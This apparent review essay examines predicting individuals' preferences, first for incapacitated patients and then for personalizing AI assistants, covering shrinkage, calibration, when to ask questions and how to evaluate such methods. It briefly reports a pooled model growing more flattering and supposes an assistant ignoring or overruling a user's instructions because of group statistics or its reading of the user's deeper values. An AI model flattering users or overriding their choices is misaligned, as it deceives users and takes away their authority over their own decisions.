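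*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor". It would start with a representative survey of 110 to 130 questions. People would say what they would want in 10 to 20 situations, each specifying the patient's mental state, the burden of treatment, and the possible outcomes with their likelihood and duration. The survey would also record demographics, health, religion, attitudes to death and experience of illness. A statistical model would then estimate how these characteristics relate to people's choices. Doctors would use its predictions only when neither the patient's wishes nor the best treatment was clear.

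Rid and Wendler reason that the average person's preferences already predict a patient's choice as well as surrogates do, so predictions that also use personal characteristics should be more accurate than surrogates. Evidence supports the claim about average preferences, but the expected improvement is a hypothesis. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, using demographics was only about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The other characteristics in Rid and Wendler's survey might improve accuracy more.

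They also point out that people who avoid thinking about incapacity are unlikely to leave a directive and may also be unwilling to answer the survey. The predictor would then have the least data on the kind of people who need it most.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Its example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her artificially. Her own writing might suggest that she would want this, even if most young women with her background would refuse.

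No one has yet completed and tested such a language model. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a prototype by Starke and colleagues that used other machine-learning methods and was up to 70.6% accurate. That is close to the surrogates' 68%, but it is weak evidence about individuals unless we know how often the most common answer would have been right.

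Earp and colleagues also cite the 85% figure from Park and colleagues' interview study, and suggest that a predictor with that accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. About 69% of the predictions were correct, almost the same as for surrogates, though the questions were very different.

### Is a group statistic the wrong kind of reason?

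Critics object to group-based predictors even if they are accurate. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) puts the objection, medical decisions should follow from the patient's own values, not from correlations across a population.

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares deciding for a person from what similar people want to a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits a car, and one company runs 99% of the blue buses in the city. A civil case normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not, yet most American courts would not find the company liable on the 99% figure alone. They would want evidence about this particular bus, such as a witness's testimony.

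One explanation is that relying on the statistic disrespects people's autonomy. It seems to treat a patient's wishes as if their age or education had caused them, when the patient may have reached them by thinking about what matters in life. Sharadin leans towards the reply that a prediction doesn't need this assumption. Suppose a dinner guest learns that people who listen to National Public Radio tend to prefer wine to ale, and brings wine for a host who listens to it. The host might take offence if the guest gave the radio station as the whole reason. But the guest can explain that the correlation was only a way to find something the host would like. Sharadin concludes only that anyone who thinks the courts are right should also worry about patient predictors.

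Under a stricter version of the objection, a prediction may use only evidence that the patient would have considered relevant. A devout woman might accept a prediction based on her faith but reject one based on her postcode, even if both were equally accurate. Earp and colleagues reply that this holds a predictor to a higher standard than we apply to relatives. If a son correctly reports what his mother said she wanted, few people would object that he never understood her reasons.

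Personal data doesn't avoid generalization either. If a patient once wrote that she would hate to depend on machines, a model may predict that she would refuse artificial feeding because people who write such things tend to refuse it. Earp and colleagues are right that she need not resemble others of her age and background, but the prediction still assumes that her words relate to her choices roughly as other people's do. Prolonging life whenever there is doubt also relies on a generalization, that most patients would want to live. The objection to group statistics is therefore more convincing as a demand for better evidence than as a ban on generalizing.

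### The right to be treated as an individual

*Differences that make a difference* describes a well-qualified woman whose prospective employer expects her to leave the job to raise children or support a spouse, because women do so more often than men. She has never considered leaving, and she complains, "Don't judge me by my group!" Philosophers discuss this as a right to be treated as an individual.

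If the right banned all group evidence, the employer could hardly use her exam results or references, which are informative only because of how people with similar results and references have performed. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen therefore considers a weaker reading, that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues more specifically that we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped their own life, and that we shouldn't judge their choices in a way that disparages their ability to choose for themselves.

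Bayes' rule shows what giving evidence its due weight involves:

odds of yes = group's odds of yes × (chance of the evidence if yes / chance of the evidence if no)

Suppose 80% of a user's group would answer yes to a question, so the odds that the user would answer yes are 4 to 1. The user then makes a remark that is 12 times as common among people who would answer no as among people who would answer yes. The odds fall to 4 to 12, which is a 25% chance of yes. The table compares this with a weaker remark, and with a model that uses an incorrect group figure of 95%.

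| Assumed share of yes in the group | No remark | Remark twice as likely from a no | Remark 12 times as likely from a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 80% | 67% | 25% |
| 95% (exaggerated) | 95% | 90% | 61% |

With the correct group figure, the weaker remark gets its full weight, but "yes" is still the best guess. The right can therefore guarantee only that evidence about the person has a fair chance to change the prediction, which may still match the group's usual answer. Over-determination, which Chen and colleagues measured, can remove that chance, as in the bottom row, where the exaggerated group figure outweighs even a strong remark by the user.

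In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly argues that wrongful stereotyping can't be defined in general as a failure to treat people as individuals. However we interpret that failure, the definition either misses some wrongful cases or doesn't explain why they are wrong. For example, an assistant might weigh all its evidence correctly and still insult a user by telling them it simplified an answer because of their age. Beeghly still thinks the complaint may be worth keeping in some form.

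### Evidence of a wish and authority to decide

Sharadin describes a use of predictors that nobody advocates, in which doctors give a patient extensive palliative care (care that relieves suffering without trying to cure) even though the patient's directive refuses it. They do so because 99.94% of people with the same demographics prefer such care.

If the directive counts only as evidence of what the patient wants, the doctors could be right. Based on the group, the odds that the patient wants the care are about 1,666 to 1. To outweigh those odds, the directive would have to be more than 1,666 times as likely to come from someone who doesn't want the care as from someone who does. It might not be, because people sometimes misjudge their own wishes or fill in forms wrongly. Overriding the directive could then give the patient a better chance of getting what they want, but many people would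 still feel that the doctors had wronged the patient.

A plausible explanation is that the directive is a decision as well as evidence of what the patient wanted. The patient had the authority to make that decision, even if it was a mistake. Statistics can help estimate what someone wants, but having the best estimate doesn't give anyone that authority.

This matters less when a patient left no instructions and can't answer now, because everyone can only guess. Even then, the patient may have cared about how others would decide. Some people wouldn't want a prediction based on their demographics or social media posts, and some would want their family to choose. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to family involvement when told that surrogates often don't know their preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews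 with 26 experienced surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, though a common view was that surrogates should control how it is used. The other five said they had decided by the patient's best interests, not by what the patient would have chosen.

An assistant's user can nearly always answer a question, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment found asking more acceptable than inferring. Guessing that someone wants a short answer matters little, because the user can see the result and ask for more. Sending a message or spending money based on a guess is more serious. Ignoring a user's instruction because similar users usually want something else is worse still.

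Earp and colleagues accept a critic's point that a predictor should look for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. For example, someone might refuse an intravenous drug only because of an extreme fear of needles. This approach seems reasonable for a patient who can no longer reconsider. But an assistant that applied it to its user could overrule any choice it classed as a lapse, even though the user was there to defend it.

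### Three separate harms

Suppose an assistant leaves formulas out of its explanations for everyone over 70, because 80% of people that age prefer explanations without them. This could harm a user in three ways.

The most obvious problem is that one in five people gets a worse explanation. This harm falls on people who are unusual for their group, and more accurate predictions would reduce it. Some surrogates in the interviews feared that predictors would be biased against minority groups, or that hospitals would use the predictors to deny expensive care.

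A retired engineer who has told the assistant about their career and still gets the simplified version can also object that the assistant treated them as interchangeable with everyone else their age. They can object even if they didn't want formulas that day. If the assistant had taken their career fully into account and still guessed wrong, they would have a poor answer but not this complaint.

The prediction can also shape what the user later chooses. Someone who never sees formulas may stop expecting them, and their chat history will then look like evidence that they like explanations without formulas. Even an accurate prediction can have this problem, because it may have become accurate by changing the user. People also can't choose options they never see, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, models left out useful options when they had a user's profile.

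This last harm rarely arises for patients who will never make another decision, but a proposal from two of Earp and colleagues' commentators would introduce it. They suggested having the predictor fill in advance directives for healthy people to check and edit. That might persuade more people to complete one, but someone who isn't sure what they want might approve a plausible draft, and the predictor would then appear to have been right. Other critics worry that families would find it hard to go against a prediction that looks like a precise answer.

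### Is it fairer to give everyone the same assistant?

A developer could avoid profiling by giving everyone the same assistant, but that wouldn't be neutral. If 70% of people prefer short answers and everyone gets them, the other 30% get answers in a style they didn't want. If there are ten such choices and people's tastes on them are unrelated, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of people will side with the majority every time, so nearly everyone would benefit from some adjustment. If tastes are correlated, fewer people lose out, but the same people lose out repeatedly, which is arguably less fair.

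Kirk, who later led the PRISM-X experiment, and three colleagues considered personalization more broadly in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (2024). The benefits they list include more useful answers, more autonomy for users, and better representation of people whose preferences standard training neglects. The risks include over-reliance, loss of privacy, profiling, and polarization as people with different views get different answers. They propose that some restrictions would apply to everyone, providers could add their own, and users could personalize the assistant within both.

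These arguments were mostly about what might happen, and PRISM-X later tested some of them. The pooled model did nearly as well as the personalized one, which suggests that people lose less with a shared assistant than the example of short answers implies. But even when the average loss is small, a minority may lose a great deal. The pooled model also became more flattering, so a developer can't avoid the risk of flattery just by refusing to personalize.

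The argument about majority taste applies best to matters such as length, tone and format. It doesn't justify giving people different answers about whether vaccines are safe. It is also a stronger argument for letting users choose than for predicting their choices, since someone who dislikes short answers can ask for longer ones. The case for prediction is strongest for people who don't know what they could ask for or who find it hard to describe what they want.

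## What can an assistant do when it does not know what its user wants?

An assistant that knows little about its user can stay close to what most people want until it has evidence that this user wants something different. It can also say how unsure it is, ask a question, or show the user what it has inferred and accept corrections.

### Giving a few ratings limited weight

Suppose a user has rated four formal responses, and the ratings average 20 points above what other people gave. Some of that difference may be taste and some may be chance. Shrinkage moves the estimate part of the way back to the population average:

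estimate = *w* × user's own average + (1 − *w*) × population average

*w* = *v* / (*v* + *s*/*n*)

Here *v* is the variance between users' true averages, *s* is the variance of the noise in a single rating, and *n* is the number of ratings. If *v* is 1 and *s* is 4, four ratings give the user's own average a weight of 0.5, so the estimate for this user is 10 points above the population average. Sixteen ratings give a weight of 0.8.

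With the same values, these are the mean squared errors in estimating a user's true average:

| Ratings | Population average | User's own average | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Shrinkage has the smallest error in every row, but these errors are averages over all users. For someone whose true average is three standard deviations from the population's, the expected squared error after four ratings is 2.5 with shrinkage and 1 without it. The error is larger because shrinkage adjusts an extreme average from a few ratings as if it were partly due to luck, but this person's true average is extreme.

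Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to the PRISM ratings. A pooled reward model scored each response, and a line converted the score into a predicted rating for each person:

rating = slope × score + offset

Raj fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 people. The line's offset reflects how generously the person rates in general, and its slope reflects how much their rating rises with the score. Raj then shrank the slopes and offsets towards the population's. The table shows the typical error, on a 100-point scale, for ratings Raj left out of the fitting.

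| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.1 |
| The same line for everyone | 25.5 |
| Each person's own line | 23.7 |
| Each person's line after shrinkage | 23.3 |

Personal lines with shrinkage had 8.6% less error than a single line for everyone. Personal lines without shrinkage achieved most of this reduction, because participants had rated about 45 responses each. Shrinkage made more difference with less data. Personal lines beat the common line from about five ratings per person with shrinkage, but needed about 20 without it. With around three ratings, even personal lines with shrinkage did worse than the common line, probably because the formula needs an estimate of the noise and three ratings are too few to provide a good one. Overall, 28.1% of people got worse predictions.

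Most of the gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.5% on their own. The method had therefore mainly captured how generously each user rates. Neither an offset nor a positive slope changes which of two responses scores higher, and accuracy on pairs of responses was 68.3% with or without shrinkage. To help an assistant choose between responses, a developer would have to shrink estimates of taste, such as how much each user values brevity. Shenfeld and colleagues' regression for new users already does something similar.

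The *n* in the formula also counts only ratings relevant to the preference being predicted. Ahn and colleagues found that most stable differences between people are specific to the question. On their figures, even if unlimited ratings on unrelated matters revealed someone's general tendency perfectly, the typical error would fall only from 26.0 to 25.2 points. A single earlier answer to the same question reduces the error far more. A hundred ratings of recipes therefore probably reveal little about how a user would like to receive bad news.

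### Stating how unsure a prediction is

If an assistant can tell how reliable its estimate of a user's preferences is, it can avoid acting confidently on a weak one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) builds a measure of this reliability into a reward model. The model gives each user a set of feature weights, as Shenfeld and colleagues' model does, but it represents the user's taste as a probability distribution, with a centre and a spread, instead of a single point. Each past choice adds an estimate with its own spread, and more precise estimates count for more. The overall spread narrows as choices accumulate.

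The model then moves uncertain predictions towards 50%. Before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, it divides the difference between the two responses' scores by:

√(1 + π × variance / 8)

The variance is large when one response's lead over the other differs widely across the features that matter to the user. Suppose a user gives brevity and formality equal weight. Response A leads by 4 points on brevity, and the responses tie on formality. The average lead is 2 points, which would normally mean an 88% chance that the user prefers A. But the variance is 4, so the model divides the average lead by 1.6 and predicts a 78% chance.

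On PRISM, the model predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model. It improved calibration much more. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

This doesn't show that the model can identify which users are hard to predict, because Lee and colleagues compared its calibration with that of an unadjusted pooled model. Moving all of the pooled model's predictions towards 50% by the same factor might have removed much of its overconfidence without using any information about individuals.

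The spread also has two causes, which an assistant should treat differently. In one of their examples, a user had a wide spread because the model had only three choices to learn from. Another user made ten choices, but these pointed to five different tastes. Asking a question could help with the first user, but the second may want different things on different occasions.

Language models can also state their certainty in words, though weaker models do this badly. On the opinion questions that Dong and colleagues used to test personalized judges, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when it stated high certainty and 60% when it didn't. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 57% and 58%, so its stated certainty didn't help predict whether it was right.

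### When a question is worth asking

If a question would settle what the user wants, an assistant should ask it when:

chance of being wrong × cost of the error > cost of the question

Suppose a wrong guess does 10 units of harm and a question does 2. If 70% of a user's group want the same thing and the assistant has no other information about the user, guessing has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10, or 3, so the assistant should ask. If it instead puts the group's figure at 95%, it calculates an expected harm of only 0.5 and guesses without asking. The 30% of users who want something else then get the wrong result, and the assistant never receives the answers that would correct its estimate. This could help the exaggerated group differences that Chen and colleagues measured to persist.

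Asking is less useful when answers are unreliable. If a user's answer reflects what they want only 90% of the time, asking reduces the expected loss from 3 to 1, which only just offsets the burden of the question. A question has no value if no answer would change what the assistant does, however unsure the assistant is.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the general version of this rule into a method for language models. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and proposes questions with a fixed set of answers. It then estimates how each answer would change those probabilities and how much better an action it could then choose. It asks the question with the largest expected gain, and stops when no question's expected gain outweighs the burden of asking it.

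The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping with vague requests. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, they set the penalty for asking a question themselves, and a real user's patience is harder to measure. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports that people often prefer getting a direct answer to being asked a question, although they are more open to questions when they want advice or help with creative work.

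The method also depends on the model's own probabilities, which may be poor. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested a related rule, in which a model asked a question if it estimated that the answer would make its leading interpretation sufficiently more likely. These estimates had zero rank correlation with a judge's ratings of the questions' value. A simple limit on the number of questions led to better ones. The tested rule considered uncertainty but not the stakes, so the result doesn't refute the full method. But it suggests that developers should check a model's estimates before using them to decide when the model should ask.

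### Which questions help

Asking a few questions can be enough if people's answers to different questions are closely linked. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the recorded World Values Survey answers of 848 people in the United States and Britain. At each step, its method chose the question expected to reveal the most about the answers it had to predict, and it stopped when the best remaining question would add too little information.

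The method used about 8 of 131 questions on average and achieved 93.5% of the accuracy improvement available from a person's full set of answers. A standard adaptive questionnaire, which assumes that one underlying trait explains all the answers, achieved 42.2% of that improvement and was 1.65 percentage points less accurate. That gap is about half of the full improvement, which must therefore have been only about 3 points.

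On another survey, which covered medicine, science, risk and general beliefs about the world, about 8 of 33 questions gave 62.5% of the improvement. The standard questionnaire did about as well with nearly ten. Personalizing with people's answers helped overall, but it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on questions where they held the majority view.

A long conversation can reveal less than a short questionnaire. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 mostly multiple-choice questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy from the interviews and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the other participants' most common answer was 40.7% accurate. Follow-up questions that the AI adapted to each person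 worked no better than fixed ones.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined the transcripts behind 453 wrong predictions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The participants had described their values and fears in general terms, which seldom indicated what they would do in a particular dilemma. By contrast, the two-hour interviews by Park and colleagues covered many of the same subjects as the survey whose answers were being predicted.

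*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also suggests that relevance matters more than a rich conversation. Deng, Liu and colleagues built digital twins of homeowners from interviews about windows and doors, then predicted each person's reactions to advertisements and marketing claims. The interviews gave better predictions than demographics alone, but adaptive interviews did no better than fixed questions. Adding the person's response to one similar task improved predictions of their ratings.

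An assistant that has to write a difficult email may therefore learn more by showing the user two short drafts than by asking about their values. But it isn't clear how closely a question has to resemble the choice the assistant is trying to predict. Su and colleagues included fixed questions about past compromises and broken rules, which are closer to dilemmas than a life story is, and these didn't improve the predictions.

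### How asking affects the user

Answering an assistant's questions can make people less critical of its responses. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and tailored its response to their answers. Two of every three responses broke a stated requirement. For example, one plan would take two weeks to install a lock when the deadline was one week.

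| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the tailored responses fitted people's preferences better. But the tailoring did not correct the errors. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty responses when the error was in a part that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed the assistant had understood the parts it asked about. An assistant that learns from acceptance could therefore overrate the responses it gives after asking questions.

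A question can also help create the preference it is meant to discover, by suggesting considerations the user wouldn't otherwise have thought of. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues doesn't show how often this happens, because it didn't measure what people would have wanted without the questions.

### Letting users correct the profile

A user's past statements and choices are usually a better starting point than a demographic label. Raj looked for links between six characteristics, including age, education and politics, and the personal slopes and offsets in PRISM. The only link that remained significant after correction for multiple tests was between gender and the offsets, and gender explained less than 2% of their variance.

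*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that follows this principle strictly. After a short conversation, it lists the user's preferences and tells the answering model to use only those, with neutral defaults for anything the conversation didn't cover. What people in general prefer is a safer source for those defaults than a guess about the user's group.

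Users can also correct what a system infers from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model first identified ten features that might matter for each type of choice, such as privacy in the dilemmas or emotional depth in films. Each participant then made 20 choices. After each one, some participants saw three inferences about what they liked. They could keep each inference, remove it, or change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

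The researchers used these edits as a starting estimate of the person's tastes, then adjusted that estimate using the choices. The table shows how much adding the edits improved predictions of the person's other choices, compared with using the choices alone.

| Type of edit | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

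The edits were most useful when the system had seen only a few choices. With the settings used in the live experiment, predictions with and without the edits were about equally accurate by the end of the session. The table shows larger gains because the researchers tuned the settings afterwards, testing them on people whose data they had not used for tuning.

Participants preferred the profiles that included their edits in all four cases, even for films with the keep-or-remove option, where the edits didn't improve accuracy. A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose. Letting users correct their profiles may still be worthwhile because people can object to an inference even if it is accurate.

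### What an evaluation should report

A study of personalization should compare its method with a baseline that treats all users alike. For survey answers, that baseline is the average answer to each question, and for assistants it is a single model trained on the same data, pooled across users. Without a pooled model, Kirk and colleagues might have credited personalization with an improvement that came mostly from learning what everyone liked.

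Another useful comparison is to give the system a different user's profile, as Xu and colleagues did. But this can't replace the comparison with the pooled model. The wrong profile may do more harm than having none, so a method could easily beat it and still do no better than the pooled model. Studies should also report how many users get worse predictions, because accuracy can rise overall while falling for a large minority.

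Researchers should also report correlations across people separately for each question. In tests of assistants, they could do this by adding a few shared requests to each session, so that several people judge the same responses.

Finally, at least some participants should answer the same questions again a few weeks later. Suppose a method's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers. If people's deviations on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.6, the square-root rule puts the limit at about 0.77, far above the method's 0.2. If that correlation is only 0.1, the limit is about 0.32, and the method is much closer to it.
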